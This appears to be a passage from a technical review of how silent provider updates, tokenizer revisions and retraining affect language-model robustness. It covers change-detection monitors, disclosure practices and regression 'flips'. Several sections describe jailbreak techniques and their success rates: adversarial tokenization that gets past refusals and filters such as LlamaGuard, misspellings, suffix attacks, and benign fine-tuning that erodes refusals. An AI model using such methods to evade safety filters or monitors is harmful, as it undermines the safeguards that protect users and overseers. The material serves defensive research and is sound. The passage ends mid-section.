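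Continuous monitoring repeats the same test many times, which increases the number of false alarms. A tester who checks an unchanged model every hour and treats any p-value below 0.05 as a change can expect about 438 false alarms a year. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, avoid this by accumulating evidence over successive comparisons and declaring a change only when the total passes a threshold. Their system sends 800 short requests every few hours, converts the answers into numerical vectors and compares these with a baseline.

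When the researchers deliberately altered a model on their own server, the system usually detected the change at the next check, but it took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. On commercial services, Moonshot's endpoint for its own Kimi K2 model was stable throughout November 2025, while nearly every check of the same model at the hosting company DeepInfra counted as a change. In December the system correctly flagged a change at another host, Parasail, although nobody had updated the model. Parasail confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed.

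### Tracking the probabilities of a single token

Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Some services return the logarithms of the 5 to 20 highest probabilities along with the answer. These numbers contain much more information than the chosen token, because a small change to the model's weights will shift them even when the answer stays the same.

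Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a service the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. An unchanged model returns slightly different probabilities each time, partly because the server processes the request together with other people's. The researchers therefore repeat the request and average the log probability of each token. They compare the averages from two periods with this formula:

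S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₘ − bₘ|) / m

Here a and b are a token's average log probabilities in the earlier and later periods, and m is the number of different tokens that appeared. A permutation test then gives the p-value, as in Gao and colleagues' method.

One comparison of detection methods used 290 altered versions of five small open models, with changes ranging from a single step of further training to severe damage. The measure of accuracy was the AUC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one. Guessing would give 0.5.

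| Method | AUC (95% confidence interval) | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Gao and colleagues' comparison of answers | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices. The confidence intervals of the two most accurate methods overlap widely, so the clearest advantage of using log probabilities is that it is cheaper. It was also far more sensitive to some alterations, reliably detecting the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, while Gao and colleagues' method needed the removal of half. All three methods struggled with LoRA, a common kind of retraining that changes the model very little.

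Because the method is so cheap, Chauvin and colleagues could monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 were on open-weight models, partly because they mostly monitored such models. But the providers that mainly host open-weight models also had more changes per year of observation. These seven providers had 34 changes in a combined 31.5 years, or about one a year per endpoint, while OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure had three in 11.3 years, or about one every four years. Someone who studies an open model through such a host, expecting it to stay fixed, should record the host and the date as well as the model's name.

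The count of 37 probably leaves out many smaller changes. To avoid false alarms, the researchers reported a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means token probabilities shifted by a factor of about 2.7 on average, and the method could detect much smaller changes in the laboratory. The 37 changes also have not been independently confirmed. The researchers wrote to four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

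### Endpoints that hide probabilities

Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes how to detect changes by finding prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. At a temperature of zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time. When two tokens are nearly tied, tiny fluctuations on the server determine which one appears, so repeated requests return both. Even a slight change to the weights can break the tie, so that only one token appears.

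The researchers search for suitable prompts by sending many very short inputs three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. They then sample each one 50 times as a reference and check it with three new samples at a time. A single check on one prompt is weak evidence, because an unchanged model that picks at random between two tied tokens will give the same token all three times in a quarter of checks. The researchers therefore combine five prompts and, on live services, require the difference to persist for at least four days.

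In laboratory tests this method reached an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year, while Gao and colleagues' method reached 0.88 and cost $67. The researchers then monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. The public changelog of one host, Together AI, confirms one of these changes. On 29 January 2026 the company began sending requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

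The method works less well on the leading commercial models. Some models do not accept a custom temperature, and others reason before they answer. On two endpoints that hid the reasoning, the researchers could not see the model's first token and had to give up on those endpoints. They also selected cheap endpoints, so their results are weak evidence of how often expensive models change.

### Why a detected change may not affect robustness

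None of these methods shows whether a model became easier or harder to attack. New hardware triggered the alarm at Parasail, but retraining that removed half of a model's refusals could trigger a similar one. The size of the shift doesn't show this either, because a new writing style can change many tokens without affecting safety.

Robustness can also change without triggering a monitor's alarm. Facchini (2026) notes in *Auditing a Moving Target* that Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. Such a filter may block many attacks yet leave the answer to a harmless test prompt, such as the letter "x", unchanged. Harmless prompts are therefore poor at detecting changes in filters, or in routers that send only suspicious requests to another model. A monitor for robustness would also need a few fixed prompts that the filters should block. A provider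 could also recognise the monitoring requests and keep serving the old model to them alone, although Chauvin and colleagues think that being caught doing this would damage its reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders would need to test for unannounced updates less often if developers recorded their changes. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine developers' public documents and APIs using a list of 29 questions, the Silent Updates Scorecard. They define a silent update as a change in behaviour without a public notice linking it to a named version and a date. The average score was 16.4 out of 37, ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. One person assigned the scores, although a co-author checked the evidence. They could not inspect parts of Meta's API.

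| Practice | Developers |
|---|---|
| Keeps a changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Compares the safety of successive versions | 6 of 9 |
| Marks safety-relevant changes in the changelog | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot that it evaluated | 1 of 9 |
| Lets outsiders match a served model to its evaluation | 0 of 9 |

Most of these companies publish safety results, but outsiders can't tell which running system the results describe. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while its API offers dated names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card doesn't explain how the two sets of names correspond. Only Anthropic names the snapshot it evaluated, but some of its results for dangerous abilities are the highest scores from several internal versions. Chatbots are harder to check than APIs because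 none of the seven developers that run both discloses which snapshot its chatbot uses.

Better records are technically possible. The hosting company Replicate labels each deployment with a hash, a code computed from its contents, and keeps older versions available under their own hashes. A tester can record the hash with an attack result and later repeat the attack on the same version. The hash wouldn't cover a developer's separate filters, which would need hashes of their own.

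### How a fairness audit went out of date

Facchini's study shows that a safety result can change while the model's name stays the same. Facchini asked language models to decide how much to invest in a start-up and varied only the founder's name, gender, origin and university. He sent 5,400 requests to GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and again a year later, using identical prompts and the same dated snapshot name. Founders from elite universities received more money both times, but the gap shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. An advantage for founders with French names fell from 0.30 to zero.

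The nine effects that Facchini measured changed significantly as a group (p = 0.005), but no single effect changed significantly under the strictest test, which treats the 36 founder names as the independent units. A repeat of the second audit five weeks later gave nearly the same results, so ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But Facchini did not record the model name that the API returned in 2025, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the weights, the hardware or something else changed. Chauvin and colleagues detected no changes on OpenAI's endpoints, but their monitoring covered at most the first few months of Facchini's year and would have missed small shifts.

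The preference for elite universities appeared in all sixteen runs, across models from five companies. Its size varied from model to model, and DeepSeek's newer model mainly funded elite founders more often rather than giving them more money. Facchini concludes that a bias can persist across a whole class of models even as the evidence about any one of them goes out of date. Jailbreaks may follow the same pattern, though Facchini did not test this, since every generation in the earlier comparisons could be jailbroken but the success rates differed widely.

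Three of the four models from the 2025 audit were no longer available through the original service a year later. Developers' stated notice periods for retiring a model ranged from none to six months, and no contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same. In the two cases that Facchini could check, OpenAI and Mistral gave three months' notice, although they had promised six in their policies. Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 8 October 2026. It announced this in its changelog, but a tester who looks only at the model's answers would miss the announcement.

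### Telling drift from noise

Repeated runs can also differ when nothing important has changed. Facchini found that the elite-university gap for GPT-5.6 Sol halved within five weeks, from 0.34 to 0.17 standard deviations. But the gap had already moved almost as much, from 0.27 to 0.42, between the first and second halves of the September run. A tester who didn't know how much the model varied within a day could easily have reported the drop as a silent update.

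Kaplan measures the random variation in models' answers before looking for change. The study covers dispositions, which are stable tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting human oversight. Every model answers the same questions twice with nothing changed in between, so any difference is noise. On questions about self-interest, the two rounds typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness and only 2% to 16% from the automated judge, so asking more questions improves precision more than using a better judge.

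Kaplan then retrained two small open models on medical advice, varying the share of harmful answers, to see how much change the test could detect. The smallest change it would catch 80% of the time is about 2.8 times the standard error. This was roughly 3 to 11 points for self-interest, depending on the model and its settings, and 11 to 23 points for harmful requests, which had only 35 questions. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a 5-point change on harmful requests would take between 170 and 760 similar questions. A result of "no significant change" therefore means little unless the tester also states how large a change the test could have missed.

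One of Kaplan's two models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its rate of acceptable answers on self-interest was only 1.2 points lower after retraining on advice that was 75% harmful than after retraining on correct advice alone, well within the noise. With reasoning off, the same weights scored 30.4 points lower. The test used plain questions with no attacker, and larger models may behave differently. But a tester who monitors a service only at its default reasoning setting could miss such a change for months.

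## What a new tokenizer changes

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters, and passes the model a number for each one. If a developer replaces the tokenizer between versions, the new model receives a stored attack as different tokens, even though the text is the same. Experiments show that how a harmful request is split can determine whether a model refuses it. The effect of a new tokenizer alone on robustness is much less clear, because developers normally retrain the model at the same time.

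### How a tokenizer cuts text

Most language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE). To build a BPE tokenizer, a program starts with a vocabulary of single characters and a large collection of text. It finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often, adds the joined pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Each joining step becomes a merge rule. To process a new text, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the merge rules in the order it learned them.

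The following two small tokenizers know every single letter but have different merge rules.

| | Tokenizer A | Tokenizer B |
|---|---|---|
| Merge rules, in order | e+a, t+ea, p+o, po+t | t+e, a+p, o+t |
| "teapot" | tea · pot | te · ap · ot |
| "teepot" | t · e · e · pot | te · e · p · ot |

The last two rows show canonical tokenizations, the ones that the tokenizers produce. Other token sequences can spell the same word. With A's vocabulary, "teapot" could also be t · ea · pot or tea · p · o · t. Each half of the word can be tokenized in three ways, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 tokenizations, only one of them canonical. B's vocabulary allows 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Only the letter-by-letter version is possible with both vocabularies. The number of tokenizations grows very quickly with length. A sentence of ten words with nine tokenizations each would have about 3.5 billion.

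Real tokenizers split words just as oddly. For example, Llama 3's tokenizer splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", although "peng" and "uin" are also in its vocabulary (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025, *Adversarial Tokenization*).

Misspelling "teapot" as "teepot" removes tokenizer A's token "tea" but leaves tokenizer B's "te" intact. The same typo can therefore disturb one model's input more than another's. Misspellings also give people who can send a model only text, not tokens, some influence over how the tokenizer splits their words.

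### Revisions in deployed models

Anthropic introduced a new tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7 and warned that the same text could take up roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as in Opus 4.6, depending on the type of content. The increase can be larger. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports running Opus 4.7's system prompt through Anthropic's token counter and getting 7,335 tokens, 1.46 times the 5,039 for Opus 4.6.

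Meta's Llama 2 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025, *TokSuite*), while Llama 3.1 has 128,256 (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026, *GlitchPatch*). Any comparison of Llama 2 with Llama 3, including those by Liu and colleagues, therefore involves a new tokenizer as well as new training. OpenAI has also changed tokenizers within the GPT line, and *TokSuite* includes those of GPT-2 and GPT-4o among the fourteen distinct designs it compares.

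Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 resists prompt injection better than Opus 4.6 but is modestly weaker in other respects. For example, it tends to give overly detailed advice on using illegal drugs more safely. Opus 4.7 also follows instructions more literally, accepts larger images, thinks for longer at high effort settings, and has new filters for cybersecurity requests, so the published results don't show what share of either change, if any, came from the new tokenizer.

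### Old attacks and faulty tokens

Some automated attacks add a string that looks like gibberish but was tuned to one model by a token-by-token search. A new tokenizer may join or split those tokens, so the string may stop working even if the new model is no more robust. An attack written in ordinary language, such as a persuasive appeal, depends more on its meaning and should survive the change better. Testers who replay both kinds of attack after a tokenizer change should therefore report the results separately.

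A new vocabulary can also introduce new weaknesses. Tang and colleagues study glitch tokens, which are vocabulary entries that a model handles wrongly. One likely cause is that developers usually build the tokenizer separately from the model, so a string can get its own token but hardly appear in the model's training data. In one example, a model correctly described an icon library when asked about "fort awesome", but described a fort-building game when the name was written without the space, which made it a single token.

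Tang and colleagues asked models to repeat each token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. Llama 3.1 8B failed at least one of these tests for 22,026 tokens, or 17.2% of its vocabulary, and Qwen3.8-27B failed for 11.9%. This is a broad definition of a glitch token, since miscounting the letters is enough to fail. The researchers cite earlier work linking glitch tokens to unsafe output but did not test attacks themselves.

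One study of glitch tokens is unusually relevant to model revisions because it involved changing the tokenizer while keeping the model's weights fixed. The researchers deleted the merge rules that produce the glitch tokens, so the models received smaller pieces instead. In Llama, this repaired about 8,100 glitch tokens (36.8%) but broke about 10,300 normal ones (9.7%). Qwen also ended up with more faulty tokens than before. Normal tokens broke because longer tokens are built from shorter ones. For example, removing the rule for "rastructure" also stopped Qwen's tokenizer from forming "Infrastructure", which the model had handled correctly.

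These are negative flips, caused by a change meant only as a repair. When Tang and colleagues instead replaced just the faulty tokens, without changing the merge rules, they fixed an average of 85.1% of the faulty tokens across ten models and broke no normal tokens.

### Filters, budgets and labels

A tokenizer revision can also affect the filters used alongside a model. Geh and colleagues tested two filters, LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma, which share their tokenizers with Llama 3 and Gemma 2 respectively. They gave each filter harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, split into tokens in ways chosen to get past the corresponding chat model. The share of requests that went undetected rose from 3.3% to 16.2% for LlamaGuard and from 53.3% to 63.3% for ShieldGemma.

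When a model gets a new tokenizer, its developer may keep an older filter that uses the old one. The filter would then have to retokenize the text, which would undo any unusual tokenization. But a misspelling might break up a telltale word for the filter and leave it recognisable to the model. Geh and colleagues tested only models and filters that shared a tokenizer, so their results don't indicate which effect would be larger.

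A new tokenizer can also change how much text fits within a token limit. Liu and colleagues limited each response to 512 tokens in their jailbreak tests. If a new tokenizer needed 1.35 times as many tokens for the same answer, that limit would allow only as much text as about 379 tokens did before. A judge might then miss harmful details later in the answer, and the attack success rate would fall although the model had not changed. Testing can also become more expensive. Anthropic kept the price per token the same for Opus 4.7, so the money for 1,000 attempts on Opus 4.6 would pay for only about 740 if token counts rose 1.35 times, the top of Anthropic's range. Setting response limits in characters and test budgets in attempts avoids both problems.

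A tokenizer can also cause scoring errors by splitting a label into several tokens. For their classification task, Liu and colleagues limited the models to single-token answers and raised the probability of the permitted labels. The Llama tokenizer splits one of the QNLI dataset's labels, "not_entailment", into five tokens, so a single-token answer can't contain it. They observed that Llama models often captured the intended meaning on this dataset without matching the required label.

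The QNLI scores therefore depend partly on how the tokenizer splits the labels. A new tokenizer that kept "not_entailment" as one token could raise both the clean and the robust score without improving the model's judgement. Testers can avoid this by choosing labels that are single tokens under every tokenizer in the comparison. Altıntaş and colleagues instead compare the probabilities of complete answers and adjust for length in bytes, which does not depend on the tokenizer.

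### Cutting the same request differently

Geh and colleagues tested whether safety training still works when a harmful request is tokenized in an unusual way but its text stays the same. They first checked how well models understand such input, using 15 multiple-choice questions and three open models with 1 to 7 billion weights. Accuracy fell only gradually as the tokenization moved further from the canonical one.

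Refusals were more fragile. The table gives average StrongREJECT scores on AdvBench. StrongREJECT is an automated judge that rates, from 0 to 1, how fully a response answers the harmful request.

| | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical tokenization | 0.023 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| Adversarial tokenization | 0.275 | 0.150 | 0.214 |
| Best of three attacks that change the text | 0.073 | 0.429 | 0.447 |

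Adversarial tokenization was the strongest single attack on Llama 3 but not on the other two models. Geh and colleagues suspect that Meta had trained Llama 3 on known jailbreaks, deliberately or not, which would explain why the text-based attacks did so poorly against it. They think adversarial tokenization works in general because pre-training covers so much text that a model learns to read many tokenizations, while safety training uses far less text and covers only the canonical one.

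Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, trained a simple classifier to recognise harmful requests from OLMo 2 7B's internal state at the end of the prompt. It identified every harmful request under canonical tokenization but only 31.7% under adversarial tokenization. Random tokenizations with the same number of extra tokens lowered its accuracy to 60.3%. A second classifier, which identified the request's topic, did no worse under adversarial tokenization than under random tokenization. The attack therefore suppressed the signal associated with refusal but did little extra damage to the model's representation of the topic.

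An attacker can use this method only by controlling the tokens. Downloaded models and services that accept token IDs allow this, but a service that accepts only text splits it into tokens itself. Misspellings, which also change the tokens, are a greater risk to customers of text-only services. When Wolf and colleagues changed eight random characters in each harmful request, the share of unsafe responses from OLMo 2 rose from zero to 19.5%.

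### Training on many tokenizations

Models can learn to depend less on a particular tokenization. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, retrained a Llama model with 1 billion weights on questions about the letters in words. After ordinary training, it answered 94% of questions correctly with the canonical tokenization, but only 6.1% when an attacker chose the tokenization. After training on randomly tokenized questions, it answered 69.6% correctly under attack and did as well as before on canonical tokenizations.

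The task may make the method look better than it is, because smaller tokens can make letters easier to identify. Some of the retrained models did better on randomly tokenized questions than on canonically tokenized ones. Steger and colleagues tested only question answering, so their results don't show whether random tokenization would preserve refusals.

Wolf and colleagues did test refusals. They split each training prompt into tokens in eight random ways and trained the model to respond to these versions as the original model responded to the canonical tokenization. One variant trained the model to match the original's output probabilities, and another trained it to match the original's internal state at the end of the prompt. The table shows the attack success rate on 200 held-out AdvBench requests before and after this training, and the change in three ability scores in percentage points.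 The training did not include the suffix attack, which adds a tuned string to the request.

| Model and variant | Adversarial tokenization | Suffix attack | Knowledge (MMLU) | Maths (GSM8K) | Instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, outputs | 32.0% → 0.5% | 41.0% → 22.5% | −2.4 | −7.5 | −21.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, internal state | 32.0% → 1.5% | 41.0% → 17.0% | −29.3 | −2.4 | −18.9 |
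| OLMo 2 7B, outputs | 40.0% → 2.8% | 65.5% → 81.6% | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B, internal state | 40.0% → 3.2% | 65.5% → 45.5% | −4.2 | −4.7 | −12.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B, outputs | 38.5% → 9.5% | 46.5% → 73.5% | −10.4 | −9.2 | −22.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B, internal state | 38.5% → 4.0% | 46.5% → 24.5% | −9.5 | −54.1 | −44.0 |

The training made all three models more robust to adversarial tokenization, but matching outputs made OLMo and Gemma easier to break with the suffix attack. A tester who measured only the weakness the training targeted would have missed this.

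The Gemma result makes matching the internal state look safer than it is, because the model became less useful to attackers partly by becoming less capable overall. It lost most of its ability in maths, and 41% of its responses to the suffix attack were degenerate, for instance a single word repeated. Wolf and colleagues reasonably did not count such responses as successes, although their judge had marked many as unsafe. With them included, the success rate would have been 64.0%, higher than before training.

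The choice of training prompts mattered as much as the tokenization. Learning to read unusual tokenizations did not by itself teach OLMo to refuse harmful requests in them. When Wolf and colleagues trained the model to match outputs on harmless prompts only, adversarial tokenization still succeeded 31.5% of the time, and the misspelled requests produced unsafe responses 26.5% of the time, more than before.

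The study also shows that small formatting errors can substantially change such measurements. The researchers first reported a success rate of 56.5% against the original OLMo model, then found that their test had left out the marker for the assistant's turn when generating responses, and a line break during the search. After they corrected both errors, the rate was 40.0%. A tokenizer revision can easily introduce such errors, because testers may have to adapt their formatting to the new model.

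### Models that differ only in their tokenizer

Geh, Steger, Wolf and their colleagues all vary how text is split into tokens while keeping the model's vocabulary fixed. A new tokenizer replaces the vocabulary, and the model then learns the new canonical tokenization in training. A model's weakness to unusual tokenizations under its own vocabulary therefore doesn't predict whether its successor will be more or less robust.

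Altıntaş and colleagues test the tokenizer's effect more directly. They trained fourteen models with about 1 billion weights each, using the same architecture, data sources and number of training steps, and varied only the tokenizer. Tokens that appeared in several vocabularies had the same initial values. They then measured how much accuracy each model lost on about 5,000 questions with typos, missing accents, unusual characters and other natural variations. Their measure is the same fraction as Liu and colleagues' performance drop rate.

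| Tokenizer | Average share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| TokenMonster (most robust) | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o | 0.24 |
| GPT-2 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.26 |
| Tekken (least robust) | 0.27 |

Replacing GPT-2's tokenizer with GPT-4o's made almost no difference on average. The choice of tokenizer mattered more for particular kinds of text. When text used decorative Unicode letters, the models lost 53% of their accuracy on average, but the one with XGLM's tokenizer lost only 11%, because that tokenizer first converts such letters to plain ones. This small preprocessing rule, which a developer might not mention in a changelog, had a far larger effect than most differences in vocabulary.

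These results concern accidents rather than attacks, and the study could not measure jailbreaks because the fourteen models had not been trained to refuse requests. Each tokenizer also had only one model, so small differences between tokenizers are hard to separate from random variation in training.

### How to isolate the effect

None of these experiments compares attacks on a model before and after a tokenizer revision. Researchers could make that comparison by extending Altıntaş and colleagues' design. They would train one group of models with the old tokenizer and another with the new one, then give both groups the same refusal training. They would need at least four training runs per tokenizer, because three per group, as in Mitra's study of Gemma, are too few to reach statistical significance.

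"The same training" can mean the same number of tokens or the same text. In Altıntaş and colleagues' study, 100 billion tokens came to about 278 gigabytes of text with one tokenizer and 471 with another. The researchers therefore trained four extra models on equal amounts of text, and found that the amount of text did not explain the differences in robustness. An experiment on attacks should include the same check, because a model trained on more text may also be better at following a complicated jailbreak.

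The researchers would then replay text attacks developed on a third model and develop new attacks on each group, with equal budgets for each. They should also send plain harmful requests and ordinary tasks, to see whether any gain in robustness comes from a loss of ability.

A cheaper version would start from an existing open model. One copy gets the new tokenizer and enough further training to use it, while a control copy gets the same further training with the old tokenizer. Suppose attacks succeed 20% of the time on the original, 26% on the control and 31% on the copy with the new tokenizer. The further training would account for 6 points of the 11-point increase and the new tokenizer for the other 5. Without the control, a tester would attribute the whole increase to the tokenizer.

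Outsiders can't run either experiment on a closed model such as Opus 4.7, but they can look for indirect evidence. Anthropic's token counter accepts the names of both Opus versions, so a tester can measure how much each stored attack's token count grew and check whether the attacks that grew most were also the most likely to stop working. That pattern would suggest that the tokenizer played a part but wouldn't prove it, because the increase depends on the type of text, and retraining may also have affected some types more than others.

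## What retraining does to robustness already gained

Most new versions of a model involve some retraining, whether or not the tokenizer changes. Retraining can raise a model's average robustness and still make it vulnerable to attacks that the previous version blocked. Further training on harmless data often makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and training on known attacks can protect it much less against new attacks than against the known ones.

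### Negative and positive flips

An update can cause negative flips, where the new version fails on something the old one handled, and positive flips, where the reverse happens. Suppose a tester replays 1,000 stored attacks. The old version blocks 900 and the new version blocks 930, but 40 attacks that the old version blocked now succeed.

| | New version blocks | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
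| Old version blocked | 860 | 40 (negative flips) | 900 |
| Old version failed | 70 (positive flips) | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The attack success rate falls from 10% to 7%, but the old version blocked 40 of the 70 attacks that work on the new one. These 40 negative flips are 4% of all 1,000 attacks, or 4.4% of the 900 that the old version blocked. Researchers use both percentages as the negative flip rate, and they can differ greatly. If the old version had blocked only 200 attacks, 40 negative flips would still be 4% of the total but 20% of the blocked attacks.

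Some flips are noise, because the same attack may fail on one run and succeed on the next against the same model. If each of the 1,000 attacks had a 10% chance of success on each run, running them twice on the same version would produce about 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 90 apparent negative flips. If the same 100 attacks always succeeded and the rest always failed, there would be none. A tester can estimate the noise by running the attacks twice on the old version, much as Kaplan did before looking for drift in models' dispositions. Only negative flips in excess of that estimate are evidence that the update reopened a vulnerability.

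### Flips in image classifiers

The idea of negative flips, inputs that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong, comes from image recognition. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two copies of a network that differed only in their random starting values. Both classified 78.3% of the test images correctly, but on 10.4% of the images only one of them was right. Replacing one copy with the other would therefore cause negative flips on about 5.2% of the images without changing the accuracy.

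To reduce such flips, Yan and colleagues trained the new model with a penalty for departing from the old model's outputs, weighted more heavily on images the old model had classified correctly. In a test with a smaller network, this cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35% of images, while the new model's error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%.

Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) showed in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* that updates meant to raise robustness also cause robustness negative flips, where an image is robust with the old model but not with the new one. They counted an image as robust if an attack could not find a small change to its pixels that made the model misclassify it. They attacked each model afresh rather than replaying the old model's attacks on the new one.

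One study ranked seven published image classifiers by robustness and tested every possible replacement of one by another on 2,000 small images from the standard CIFAR-10 dataset. Even when the new model was more robust on average, roughly 2% to 6% of the images became newly vulnerable. In one update, the error rate under attack fell from 41.55% to 40.65%, a net gain of 18 images. Under attack, 144 images went from wrongly to correctly classified (positive flips), while 126 went from correctly to wrongly classified (negative flips).

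Angioni and colleagues then developed a training method to limit the damage. It starts from the more robust new model and minimises this sum over the training images:

Σ max [γ · L(y, new(x′)) + α · D(new(x′), start(x′)) + β · C(x′) · D(new(x′), old(x′))]

Here x′ is an altered version of a training image and y is the correct label. For each image, an attack searches for the permitted alteration that maximizes the value in brackets, and training then adjusts the new model to reduce that value. L measures the new model's error. D measures the distance between two models' outputs, so the second term keeps the new model's outputs close to those of its starting point. In the third term, C(x′) is 1 if the old model classifies the altered image correctly and 0 otherwise, so the new model learns to match the old one only where the old one was right. The weights α, β and γ sum to 1.

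The researchers tested the method on ten updates that improved both accuracy and robustness but caused many robustness negative flips. The table shows the average change in percentage points compared with installing the new model unchanged, and lower is better in every column.

| Further training | Ordinary error | Error under attack | Robustness negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues' method | −4.62 | +15.14 | +11.05 |
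| The same method with attacks added to training | −2.59 | +4.38 | +2.16 |
| Angioni and colleagues' method | −1.62 | +0.29 | −0.18 |

The new method reduced robustness negative flips only slightly, from about 4.9% to 4.7% of images, a difference of roughly four images in 2,000. Its main achievement was to improve accuracy without the loss of robustness that the other two methods caused. In one update, Yan and colleagues' method cut the ordinary error rate from 12.89% to 5.35% but raised the error rate under attack from 40.65% to 84.05%. A developer who checks only for regressions in ordinary performance could therefore approve an update that removes most of a model's robustness.

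### From images to language models

Negative flips are common in language models too. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) examined five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each update raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points. But on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, every new model failed at least 8% of the problems its predecessor had solved. The models ran at temperature zero, so random word choice can't explain the failures.

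*MUSCLE* (2024) reports negative flip rates above 60% in some updates, and more flips when the new model was only slightly better than the old one. Some of its tests count any drop in a summary's score as a flip, which inflates the numbers.

Flips are also hard to predict. The old model's confidence helped somewhat to predict them on multiple-choice questions, but on HumanEval it was little better than guessing. If the same is true of attacks, testers can't save money by replaying only those that the old version barely resisted.

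Regressions can also affect whole categories of security problem. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) had 32 models from seven families write programs, then ran each program on an input designed to exploit a particular weakness. In every family, the newest flagship model wrote more code that both worked and was secure than the first flagship did. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no integer overflow errors, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of them among the newest models. The study measured the security of the code that models write, not whether an attacker can manipulate the models.

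In one category, the researchers found that newer models did worse because they chose a more sophisticated solution. Older models had used a plain text search, while the newest ones from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek used a more flexible kind of pattern matching, which an attacker could exploit to exhaust the computer's resources.

As with images, an average can hide flips wherever two language models make different mistakes. The rate of 2% to 6% does not carry over, because Angioni and colleagues could specify exactly how far an attacker may alter an image, and there is no comparable limit on what someone can write to a chatbot. A failed search for an attack is also weaker evidence of robustness than it is for images. In *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence against prompt injection, an automated attacker that adapts to its target made no progress against most combinations of model and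 defence. *RAISED* does not treat this as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to attacks prepared in advance.

The training method would also need changes because it directly compares the outputs of the old and new models. Sheng and Lu point out that token-by-token comparisons fail when two versions have unrelated tokenizers.

### Harmless training data and weaker refusals

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a small dataset for a particular purpose. Research in 2023 showed that fine-tuning on a small amount of harmful data could remove a model's safety training. By 2024, teams led by Xiangyu Qi and Luxi He had found that even harmless data could weaken it, as Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*.

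Cao and colleagues repeated such experiments on a larger scale. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using five harmless datasets and three training runs for each combination of model and dataset. Most runs used only 1,600 examples and LoRA, the light form of retraining that the log-probability monitors had trouble detecting. They then sent each version 288 plain harmful requests. The table shows the LoRA results.

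| Model | Harmful requests answered before | Versions at least 10 points worse | Harmful requests answered by those versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 34.0–59.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.1% | 9 of 15 | 23.3–33.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 24.3% | 9 of 15 | 46.2–91.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.3% | 4 of 15 | 18.1–23.6% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 1.0% | 10 of 15 | 11.8–47.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.4% | 7 of 15 | 13.2–35.8% |
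| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 11.1–21.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.1% | 9 of 15 | 13.2–21.9% |

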